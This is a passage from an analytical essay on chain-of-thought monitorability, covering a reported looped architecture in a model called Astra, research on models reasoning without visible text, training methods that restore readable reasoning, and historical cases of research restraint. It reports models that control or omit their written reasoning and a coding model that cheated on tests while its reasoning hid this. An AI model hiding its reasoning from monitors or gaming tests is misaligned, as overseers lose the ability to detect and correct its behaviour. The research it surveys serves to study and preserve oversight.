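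Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6 minutes, so the newer model could handle problems more than eight times as long. The institute warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's result, meaning that Astra may have seen some of the problems or their solutions during training and remembered answers instead of working them out. The testers also had limited time.

Outside researchers who ran Astra on a broader suite of 37 tests got a rough range of 8 minutes to an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for the older GPT-5.5. That range is also uncertain, because Astra scored almost perfectly on ten of the tests and there were too few long tasks to show the limit of its ability. The researchers therefore added imaginary harder tests and assumed Astra would fail them all. Both estimates still show a large improvement, and contamination of one set of competition problems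 would not explain gains on so many different tests.

Neither estimate isolates the effect of recurrence. The increase is fairly close to the sixfold gain that the rule about layers would predict for a doubling of depth, but this could easily be a coincidence. Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's but did not say how either compares with Sol's. Astra also differs from Sol in its training, and OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the change to a generally smarter model. Measuring the effect of recurrence would require training an otherwise identical model without the loop and giving it the same problems. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

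### A dial, or a few more layers

Some people consider the change small because every transformer already does some of its thinking without writing it out. An AI researcher who posts as xuan pointed out that looped transformers had been around for years and do not remove the chain of thought. In xuan's view, looping affects monitoring in the same way as adding layers, except that the number of layers can vary. Evidence that Astra does the equivalent of about 100 forward passes before each token would have changed xuan's mind. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, made a similar comparison, noting that a model with more loops may need to write fewer reasoning tokens, but so may a bigger model, as when a user moves from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol.

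Pachocki's figure supports this reading, at least for Astra as OpenAI released it. But many of the critics were worried about later models. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, warned that if OpenAI pushed the technique further, it could increase the recurrence enormously and destroy the value of the written reasoning. Greenblatt compared the number of loops to a dial. Even if the setting is low today, the design may still let someone turn it up with little or no extra training.

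Loops are easier to add than layers. Adding layers to an ordinary transformer slows all of its training, and a developer can't add more to a finished model just by changing a setting. With a looped model, a developer can train with few loops to save compute and raise the number later. According to the post on Astra's architecture, someone is therefore much more likely to build a looped model that takes 10,000 steps per token than an ordinary transformer that does. Pachocki's figure still reassured the author, who saw no reason to fear a looped model more than an ordinary one of equal depth.

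The disagreement is therefore largely about whether more loops would be worth having, and the research so far gives each side some support. Huginn was trained with an average of 32 loops and could make use of 64, which is the kind of adjustable loop count Greenblatt had in mind. But the larger projects since then have used fewer. Ouro has four loops, and Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, of which about two billion are active for each token, has two. According to an AI-written literature survey included in the post, one group found in 2026 that small looped models of the standard kind got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, though a stabilized version trained with up to twelve.

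These results suggest that more recurrence doesn't always make a model better. But they come from models far smaller than Astra, and OpenAI would know much more than outsiders about what happens at that scale. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, took a position between the two camps. He was not very worried about twice GPT-4's effective depth, but thought there was a serious risk of sliding from there to many loops. His view seems the fairest reading of the public evidence.

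### Whether rivals have followed

Other developers have released looped models, including Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini. Raschka compares Astra's reported design with that of Nanbeige 4.2, a Chinese model that also repeats layers. Neither Inkling 2 Mini nor Nanbeige 4.2 is in the same class as Astra, and it isn't clear that either company was responding to OpenAI. Ouro and Loopie both came out before the news about Astra.

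There is little evidence about whether OpenAI's main competitors use recurrence. One commenter under the post on Astra recalled speculation in April and May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a looped transformer, and asked whether anyone had since confirmed or refuted it. The speculation was based on the model's results on a test of searching through networks. This is a rumor, but if it were true, Anthropic would have adopted recurrence before OpenAI.

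The lack of public evidence that other developers use recurrence is a weaker sign that they don't than it would be in most industries. Astra's design became known through a leak, and OpenAI left it out of its own announcement that day. A competitor could have adopted the same technique in the autumn of 2026 without anyone outside the company finding out. The claim that every leading developer will adopt recurrence therefore remains unproven, and outsiders are poorly placed to test it.

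### Demand, supply and the missing brake

The case supports the demand premise fairly well. A leading company already had reasoning models that sold, and if the report is right, it still changed the architecture to improve them. The pressure seems to have been for better results at a given cost, as it was with the hybrids.

Support for the supply premise is weaker. The Information reported that the technique improved Astra's performance, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model without it. A few loops also add little expressivity in the theorists' sense. Astra could be much better than Sol mainly because of its data, size and training.

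The no-brake premise gets mixed support. There was already something of a norm against moving reasoning out of text. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and others had asked developers in a 2025 paper to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. If the report is right, the norm did not keep recurrence out of Astra, but it may have reduced how much OpenAI used. OpenAI says it limited the depth to keep the reasoning readable, and it reported the loss of monitorability when it released the model.

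That restraint would hold back capability gains only if deeper versions of Astra performed better and OpenAI kept declining to use them. Outsiders cannot tell whether more loops would have helped. Kahn found that several safety experts worried less about OpenAI's own limit than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might."

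## OpenAI's studies of why models need to write less of their reasoning

If every AI company had kept the transformer without adding loops or other recurrence, models would probably still need less written reasoning than they did a year ago. On November 10, 2026, Pachocki and fourteen colleagues published a study of what makes a chain of thought less useful to an overseer. They examined four factors, which were architecture, how well a model predicts text, reinforcement learning, and training data that AI models wrote. A developer can change the last three without changing the architecture.

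### Two proxies for monitorability

The study uses two proxies for monitorability. One is no-CoT capability, a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and so without revealing how it solved them. The other is CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its written reasoning contains. One example in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, from March 2026, is an instruction to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in only 2.7% of its chains of thought, compared with 61.9% of its final answers. A low controllability score is good for safety, because a model that can't control its reasoning will probably struggle to hide anything in it.

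Neither proxy measures what a model actually leaves out. Someone who can do a sum in their head may still show the working, and no-CoT capability only indicates how much a model could leave unwritten. Pachocki and colleagues accept that the proxies are imperfect, but conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They found these effects:

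| Change | Effect | Would a ban on more expressive architectures prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity before fine-tuning | More no-CoT capability | Only where the new architecture lowered the perplexity |
| Some architectural changes | More no-CoT capability | Yes, if the change adds expressivity |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability | No |
| Training data written by models | Can increase controllability | No |

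### Lower perplexity and unwritten reasoning

The effect of perplexity matters most for the forecasting argument, because lowering perplexity is the purpose of the first and largest stage of training. Lowering it would plausibly increase no-CoT capability, because much of the text on the web gives answers without showing how anyone reached them. If a page states that 17 × 24 = 408, a model that hasn't memorized the product can predict "408" confidently only by doing the multiplication inside its forward passes. Ordinary training on text therefore directly rewards unwritten reasoning.

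*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 5, 2026) collects evidence for this link. It reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models, before any fine-tuning, and what the fine-tuned versions can do without a chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons (the length of task they can do without writing out their reasoning), and draganover wants every leading developer to do the same.

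The available figures come from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, so they warrant some caution. It reports that an internal OpenAI model can, without any visible reasoning, do tasks that take a person 25 minutes (range 15 to 50). If the trend continues, models will reach an hour in 2027. The post also checked the relationship on 25 open-weight models.

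The UK AI Security Institute estimates about half an hour for Astra, and outside researchers give a similar figure. These estimates use different tasks, so their closeness to 25 minutes means little, but both are well above the estimates for earlier GPT models.

Outsiders have trouble measuring this ability because companies do not always let users turn reasoning off. For example, OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra without reasoning. According to Barlark, the December post excluded Claude models that reasoned on more than 10% of the samples, and counted any remaining sample with reasoning as wrong. Counting those samples as wrong could make a model look less capable than it is.

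A correlation across generations of models also can't show that lower perplexity is why models need to write less of their reasoning. A newer model usually has lower perplexity, but it has also been trained on better data and with more reinforcement learning, either of which might help it solve problems without writing out its reasoning. The causal claim is still credible, because training on text exercises the ability that the tests measure.

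Perplexity is only part of the explanation. In one experiment on looped transformers, a looped model predicted text less well than a deeper model without loops but solved more word problems. This fits the conclusion Barlark attributes to the post, that stopping the growth of no-CoT capability probably requires stopping improvements in perplexity but would also take more than that. Anyone who wants to use perplexity to pace AI development would have to allow for capability gains that perplexity doesn't reflect.

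### Reinforcement learning reversed direction

OpenAI's findings on reinforcement learning changed within a year. In December 2025, its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitorability rose early in two of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. The company warned that two runs were limited evidence and that much larger ones might do harm. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* found that controllability was higher in larger models but fell with more reinforcement learning.

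In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collects OpenAI's test results and its employees' explanations. When its chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Tomek Korbak, who was investigating the cause at OpenAI, found that Astra's controllability had risen during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

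The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability is compatible with the earlier findings if the effect depends on how much of this training a company does and on which tasks. Pachocki's September essay, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, suggests how the tasks might matter. Models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from pressure.

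This affects how much developers could do about the problem. A company cannot easily give up lower perplexity, because that is much of what makes a model better. It has more choice over which tasks it uses in reinforcement learning and how much model-written text it trains on.

### Whether intelligence alone explains Astra's decline

When OpenAI released Astra, Korbak attributed its lower monitorability to "a jump in intelligence" rather than to architectural changes or direct pressure on the chain of thought. Mowshowitz agrees that greater capability explains much of the decline but thinks the decline is too large for that to be the only cause, and calls the unexplained part "dark matter".

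Based on the trend and Astra's general ability, Mowshowitz would have expected a time horizon without chain of thought of five to nine minutes, but it was about thirty. Mowshowitz also knows of nobody who predicted such a large fall in monitorability, and notes that OpenAI had changed the architecture, though the company thinks this had little effect.

Monitorability fell most in tests where a model's reasoning could count against it, such as tests of destructive actions, and stayed nearly the same in many others. This is another reason to doubt that capability alone caused the drop, since a model that had simply become smarter might be expected to write less reasoning in all the tests. But the tests also differ in how much written reasoning they require, and Mowshowitz accepts that capability alone could still explain the pattern. Other possible causes include accidental pressure on the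 reasoning during training, and pretraining data that now contains many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought.

The gap between nine minutes and thirty is less certain than it looks, because the institute's figure may be too high and the outside researchers' range starts at eight minutes, which is within what Mowshowitz expected. The December post offers stronger support. According to Barlark, Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above a line fitted to earlier models on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about eight above on another. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its own line, which pulls the line toward Astra and makes the model's score look normal.

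If those figures are right, lower perplexity does not explain all of Astra's no-CoT capability, but they don't show that loops explain the rest. Standard deviations can also exaggerate a gap when the line is fitted to a few models that happen to lie close to it. Still, the reported loops are an obvious possible explanation, because they add computation before each token, and lower perplexity may not reflect their full effect.

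The November study supports part of each side's case. Better text prediction increases no-CoT capability, as OpenAI's explanation requires. But Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes had an effect, and they link controllability to training methods and data. "A jump in intelligence" is therefore too simple as a general explanation for falling monitorability. The study's summary does not give each factor's contribution to Astra's decline, so the argument about loops remains unresolved.

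Mowshowitz hopes that OpenAI is wrong. OpenAI could correct the decline in its next model if a training mistake caused it. But if greater intelligence caused it, each better model would be harder to monitor than the last, whatever its architecture.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models before release also show a decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Companies can still monitor what a model does as well as what it writes. Korbak said that monitors with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions still worked reliably.

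### Choosing a smaller model that writes more

A company that wants readable reasoning can get more of it without any new technique, if it is willing to pay. This is the most practical result in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the full paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 findings. The researchers built 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, in which one AI model tries to work out something about another's behavior, such as whether it cheated on a coding task.

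OpenAI's researchers scored monitorability by multiplying two rates: how often the monitor detects the behavior when it is present, and how often it reports no such behavior when there is none. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

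Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. To test the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers then ran each model with different amounts of reasoning and compared how easy the models were to monitor at equal capability.

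A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often reach about the same capability as a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A smaller model does less computation for each token, so it has to write down more of the reasoning that a larger model can do internally. A company that chooses the smaller model uses more computing power in total and may lose a little capability, which Guan and colleagues call a "monitorability tax".

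The comparison also left out the extra time customers may have to wait for answers. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so chance differences between runs could have affected the results. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off may not hold more widely. Even if it does, at the highest levels of capability there may be no smaller model that can catch up by writing more.

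Companies usually have a commercial incentive to shorten a model's reasoning. Astra's shorter reasoning makes it cheaper to use, while accepting the monitorability tax means running longer reasoning that customers may not value. A company that always accepted the tax would be showing restraint, and rivals that did not could offer faster answers.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to question the model after it responds, while its earlier reasoning is still in the context. Guan and colleagues asked follow-up questions about the behavior they were trying to detect and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The model's new reasoning helped more than its direct answers did. A company could ask these questions only in suspicious cases, so they would add little compute, but the results are preliminary.

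### Pushing reasoning back into text

Developers could also try to make models put more of their reasoning into words, possibly with an early-exit architecture, which lets a model choose a token after using only some of its layers. Rewarding the model for stopping early would leave less computation between tokens, so a hard problem would need more written steps. This is roughly the reverse of looping. It would make the text longer, a drawback similar to the monitorability tax. The reward would also have to stay in place, because the model could still use the remaining layers.

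Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, left the architecture alone and rewarded chains of thought that carry information about the output. The model answers the same question several times. For each answer, the training software checks how likely that answer is after the model's own reasoning, then compares this with the average across the reasoning from all the attempts. Leaving out an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward is

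log *P*(answer | question, own reasoning) − log [average of *P*(answer | question, each attempt's reasoning)]

Suppose there are four attempts, and one attempt's answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning of each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the answer is three times as likely after its own reasoning as it is on average, and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the answer had a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning wouldn't make the answer any easier to predict than reading the question alone.

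The method doesn't require a monitor or a list of bad behaviors, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. The method focuses on the least informative chains of thought. A penalty discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, and so from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

In their first experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to shorten its reasoning. This saved tokens but made the reasoning less complete and harder to understand. They then applied their method to the resulting model. Another AI model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4.

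| Test | Rating before shortening | Rating after shortening | Lost rating recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The method recovered over half of the loss on GPQA-Diamond but gave up about a fifth of the token savings. It was least effective on AIME, where it also gave up the most savings. The original losses were small, however, so the method changed scores by less than two tenths of a point on the scale.

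A small coding model had learned to cheat on tests, but its reasoning rarely revealed this, so a monitor reading the reasoning caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After training with the new method, the monitor caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised the detection rate to just 3.9%, so little of the gain came from length. When the method was used without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating, but false alarms rose to 20.1%.

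Anwar and colleagues also found improvements in models that they had not deliberately made harder to monitor. This is good evidence that readable reasoning depends partly on training choices, and that a decline in readability is not always permanent. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, and the seven-billion-parameter coding model was far weaker than Astra. The method also doesn't remove a model's ability to work without writing out its reasoning. If a model would give the same short answer regardless of the reasoning it wrote, the reward has little effect, and such cases become more common as no-CoT capability grows.

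### What a ban on expressive architectures would leave

If a law or an agreement limited every developer to ordinary transformers, they would have to give up looped models and the more expressive hybrids, along with any savings in data or memory from those designs. Companies could still lower perplexity by other means, as with the larger Olmo transformer, and the November results suggest that this would also increase what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

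This counts against the supply premise, but it does little to help anyone trying to stop capability growth. A ban on one kind of architecture would slow that growth only a little, even if every company obeyed it, because companies would use the methods that remained legal to improve performance.

The ban could still protect some monitorability, because no developer could increase the number of loops in a finished model. How much more monitorability it would preserve depends largely on how much of Astra's jump in no-CoT capability came from its reported loops. If the loops caused most of the jump, banning them would have kept models dependent on written reasoning for longer, perhaps by a generation or more. If lower perplexity caused most of it, Astra would have been almost as hard to monitor without loops.

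## Research that scientists and states held back in other fields

A ban on recurrent designs would protect readable reasoning only if developers obeyed it, and according to the no-brake premise they would not obey for long. Attempts to hold back AI are recent, so both sides of this argument rely heavily on the history of other technologies.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a careful version of the inevitability claim, which Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom argues that funding affects which capabilities come first, but that neglected ones will still arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress makes the direct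 route easy enough to need very little effort.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. He does not try to rule out either possibility, and he accepts that someone might find the conjecture plausible without thinking it strictly true.

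The conjecture is about capabilities rather than any particular technology, so a permanent worldwide ban on looped transformers would be compatible with it if developers reached the same capability some other way. Developers could also obtain a capability without using it. Because the conjecture has no dates, it supports only the weakest reading of "inevitable", that the gains will come eventually.

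### Mechanize's argument from simultaneous invention

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. The essay comes from Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy.

They first cite simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found irrigation, taxes and a professional army. Kelly (2010) had similarly argued that if history could run again, the same inventions might well appear in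 much the same order.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that few inventors are indispensable. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminum. But nobody was asking Hall and Héroult to stop, so their case is little evidence of what happens when a whole field agrees to hold back. Lists of simultaneous inventions also omit anything that was never invented.

The second kind of evidence concerns economic and military advantage. Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly ended nuclear power, but think this was easy because coal, gas and oil could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them. They also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed within five years.

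Human cloning is harder for them to explain, and they call it an apparently genuine counterexample. They argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage, so a single generation without it proves little. They conclude that people will fail to prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, though they may be able to delay it. This conclusion is much narrower than the claim that choices make no difference.

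The company has a stake in the conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago summarizes the essay's message as that people should join what they can't beat, but argues that societies can choose to develop some technologies before others.

### Grace's argument that restraint is ordinary

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, thinks people make real choices about technology and that economic forces constrain those choices less than many assume. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies whose progress seems to have slowed drastically because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. One of her strongest examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000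 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s.

Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria. No one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The delay is evidence against the claim that inventions follow quickly once they become possible.

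Grace describes her examples as guesses, and they vary widely in how much restraint people showed. They include nuclear weapons, which several countries have built in large numbers. The list shows that people often slow valuable technologies, but it is much weaker evidence that they can prevent one.

She has also asked whether people who think technology can't be slowed down also think it can't be sped up. Funding, regulation and the cost of materials presumably affect its pace in both directions. This objection applies to Barnett and colleagues, because they present hastening automation as a real choice. Slowing a technology may be harder than speeding it up, however, because a single company can speed it up by itself, while slowing it usually requires restraint from everyone who could take that company's place. This difference matters less when one developer is far ahead, because its delay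 alone slows the whole field.

Fear of rivals is the usual reason for thinking that such restraint will fail. Grace tests this with a simple game between two players. Building a weapon or an AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is also some chance of a catastrophe in which both lose ten. With a 50% chance of catastrophe, one player can expect these results:

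| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint is stable if each expects it. With the same payoffs, building is better whatever the rival does when the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and holding back is better whatever the rival does when it is above 90%.

Grace made up the numbers, and the result depends heavily on them. If each player loses 100 units in a catastrophe instead of ten, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. In surveys she cites, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%. On that estimate, whether building is always the better choice depends on how much worse extinction is than losing to a rival.

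### Recombinant DNA: a seven-month pause and years of rules

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that bacteria carrying the virus's genes might infect people, and Berg put further experiments on hold.

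According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some scientists who requested materials from a laboratory in the field were planning the same kind of experiment that Berg had given up two years before. This would be expected from Mechanize's argument. Berg's restraint had achieved little, so he and ten colleagues asked the whole field to stop.

Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

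- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where natural strains lacked them
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria

Experiments with other animal DNA could continue, though in their letter Berg and his colleagues urged scientists not to undertake them lightly. They acknowledged that they were acting on a potential risk that nobody had demonstrated, and that some worthwhile research might never happen. In an interview for the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg later stressed that they had never considered every experiment dangerous.

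No law or funder enforced the pause. Many scientists objected to it, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. It ended after seven months, when scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. According to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues), the 155 participants included 51 from organizations outside the United States and 21 from the news media.

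Participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference voted overwhelmingly to let most recombinant DNA work resume under safety rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was among the few who voted against. The evening before, a lawyer had spoken about scientists' potential liability if their experiments hurt someone, which apparently frightened many participants into reaching an agreement. The organizers' published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), matched four levels of risk with four levels of containment and kept some experiments off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

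In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines based on the conference's recommendations. Laboratories under the strictest rules needed airlocks, and staff had to shower before leaving. Some experiments had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. A scientist who ignored the rules could lose NIH funding. Legislators proposed controls, but none became law.

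The NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that the dangers were small. The restraint ended for a good reason, but nobody found out whether it would have lasted if the dangers had been serious. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a report comparing the episode with work on AI risk, suggests that the conference is weak evidence about whether scientists would have shut down a large part of their field. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

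### Heritable genome editing: a norm that survived a violation

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way to cut DNA. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another Asilomar organizer, urged scientists not to use it to make babies for the time being. An international summit that December concluded that going ahead would be irresponsible until there was better evidence of safety and broad public agreement, but that laboratory research could continue.

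In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to protect them. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, but none had publicly warned about them. A third child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

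Since 2015 the US Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create gene-edited babies. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited creating them, and none clearly allowed it.

The norm against human genetic modification has probably kept the number of genetically modified births very small, though it did not prevent the first ones. No others had become public by late 2025. Grace considers this a notable case because countries avoided the technology without much explicit coordination, even though it might have made them more competitive.

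Embryo editing is the closest of the three cases to a counterexample to the no-brake premise, because a whole field has held back for about a decade. But editing can make unintended changes, or change only some of an embryo's cells, so many doctors would have waited even without a norm against it. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. The field therefore gives up little by holding back, and by Mechanize's reasoning the restraint should last only as long as that remains true. In 2025 several American startups set out to develop embryo editing, and one raised about $30 million.

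### The Soviet biological weapons program

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, yet it was greatly expanding a secret biological weapons program around the time the treaty took effect in 1975. It did this partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

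The convention had no inspectors. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the true scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and money was short, so the treaty was only part of the reason. Foreign inspectors never got full access to the military laboratories, and the US government still says that Russia has an offensive program.

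Soviet scientists also worked on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, including strains that cause plague and anthrax. In the 1974 letter, scientists everywhere had been asked to put off work of this kind. It isn't clear that any of the Soviet work took place during the seven-month pause, but outsiders would not have known if it had. Historians who write that everyone observed the moratorium can only be describing scientists who worked in the open.

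The United States continued to forgo biological weapons even though its main rival, the Soviet Union, was cheating. It still had nuclear weapons, which made biological ones easier to give up. Soviet officials reportedly did not believe that the Americans had stopped, so the lack of inspections may have weakened their own reasons to comply.

### The conditions under which restraint held

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Heritable genome editing | Soviet weapons |
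|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for going ahead | Scientific credit soon, products years later | Small so far | A possible military advantage |
| Who could do it | A small field, mostly dependent on grants | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | A few states |
| Visibility of violations | High, because scientists wanted to publish | Low before a birth, higher afterward | Very low |
| Agreement on the danger | Enough to act, despite prominent critics | Wide on safety, less so on ethics | Soviet leaders wanted the weapons because they were dangerous |

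Whether restraint holds seems to depend less on how many actors could break it than on what they would gain and whether others would notice. Many clinics could have attempted genome editing and almost none did, but one sponsor broke a treaty that needed the cooperation of only a few states. A biologist who broke the 1974 pause could gain little without publishing the result, and publishing would have revealed the breach, whereas a state can gain from a weapon it keeps secret.

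Commercial reward had mixed effects on restraint. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who both signed the 1974 letter, applied for a patent on recombinant DNA technology that same year, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies, but Grace found that companies followed them more strictly than most universities did, partly because companies had more money for safety. Berg, however, believed that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research. Companies may therefore accept safety rules readily while making an outright ban harder.

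Three well-known cases are too few to establish which condition matters most, and there aren't many others like Asilomar. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* looks for cases in which scientists called for a pause until they could meet, and finds at least two, with several other contenders. The historical record is also incomplete, because violators may never get caught and scientists who quietly drop a dangerous idea rarely announce it.

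### How well the comparison with AI works

Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar approach would work again. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), he attributes its success partly to speed, because the scientists settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form. He thought a similar conference would fail on newer disputes in biology, where people have money at stake or disagree about basic values. Both are true of AI. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that agreement was easier in 1975 because the field was small and less competitive. An essay reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society in 2025 argues that letting scientists regulate themselves has led to public distrust in the long run.

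AI also lacks a funder like the NIH, because the leading companies pay for their own research. Outsiders can't easily see how a model works, and in this respect a looped model is more like a secret weapons program than a published experiment. But employees can still talk. The report that Astra uses recurrence came out before Astra was released, whereas the Soviet program stayed largely hidden for about fifteen years.

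Other differences make restraint in AI look easier. Only a handful of companies can train a model as capable as Astra, probably fewer than the laboratories that could splice genes in 1974. Grace's 2015 report noted that respected biologists had led the action on recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led the action on AI risk. That contrast is weaker now that OpenAI's chief scientist warns publicly about a race into unmonitorability. But "more expressive models" is a much vaguer category than the specific experiments that biologists wanted to stop in 1974.

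Barnett and colleagues think AI is especially hard to restrain because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. This is a serious argument against giving up advanced AI altogether, but it applies less well to a single architecture. They also say that people can restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs little more. Schwethelm and colleagues found that, in smaller models, adding layers is a better use of computing power than repeating them. If that also holds for the largest models, ordinary transformers are a good substitute for heavily looped ones, and avoiding deep recurrence would be more like giving up nuclear power than giving up nuclear weapons. If many loops turned out to give a large advantage, it would be more like giving up nuclear weapons.

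### Delay and permanent prevention

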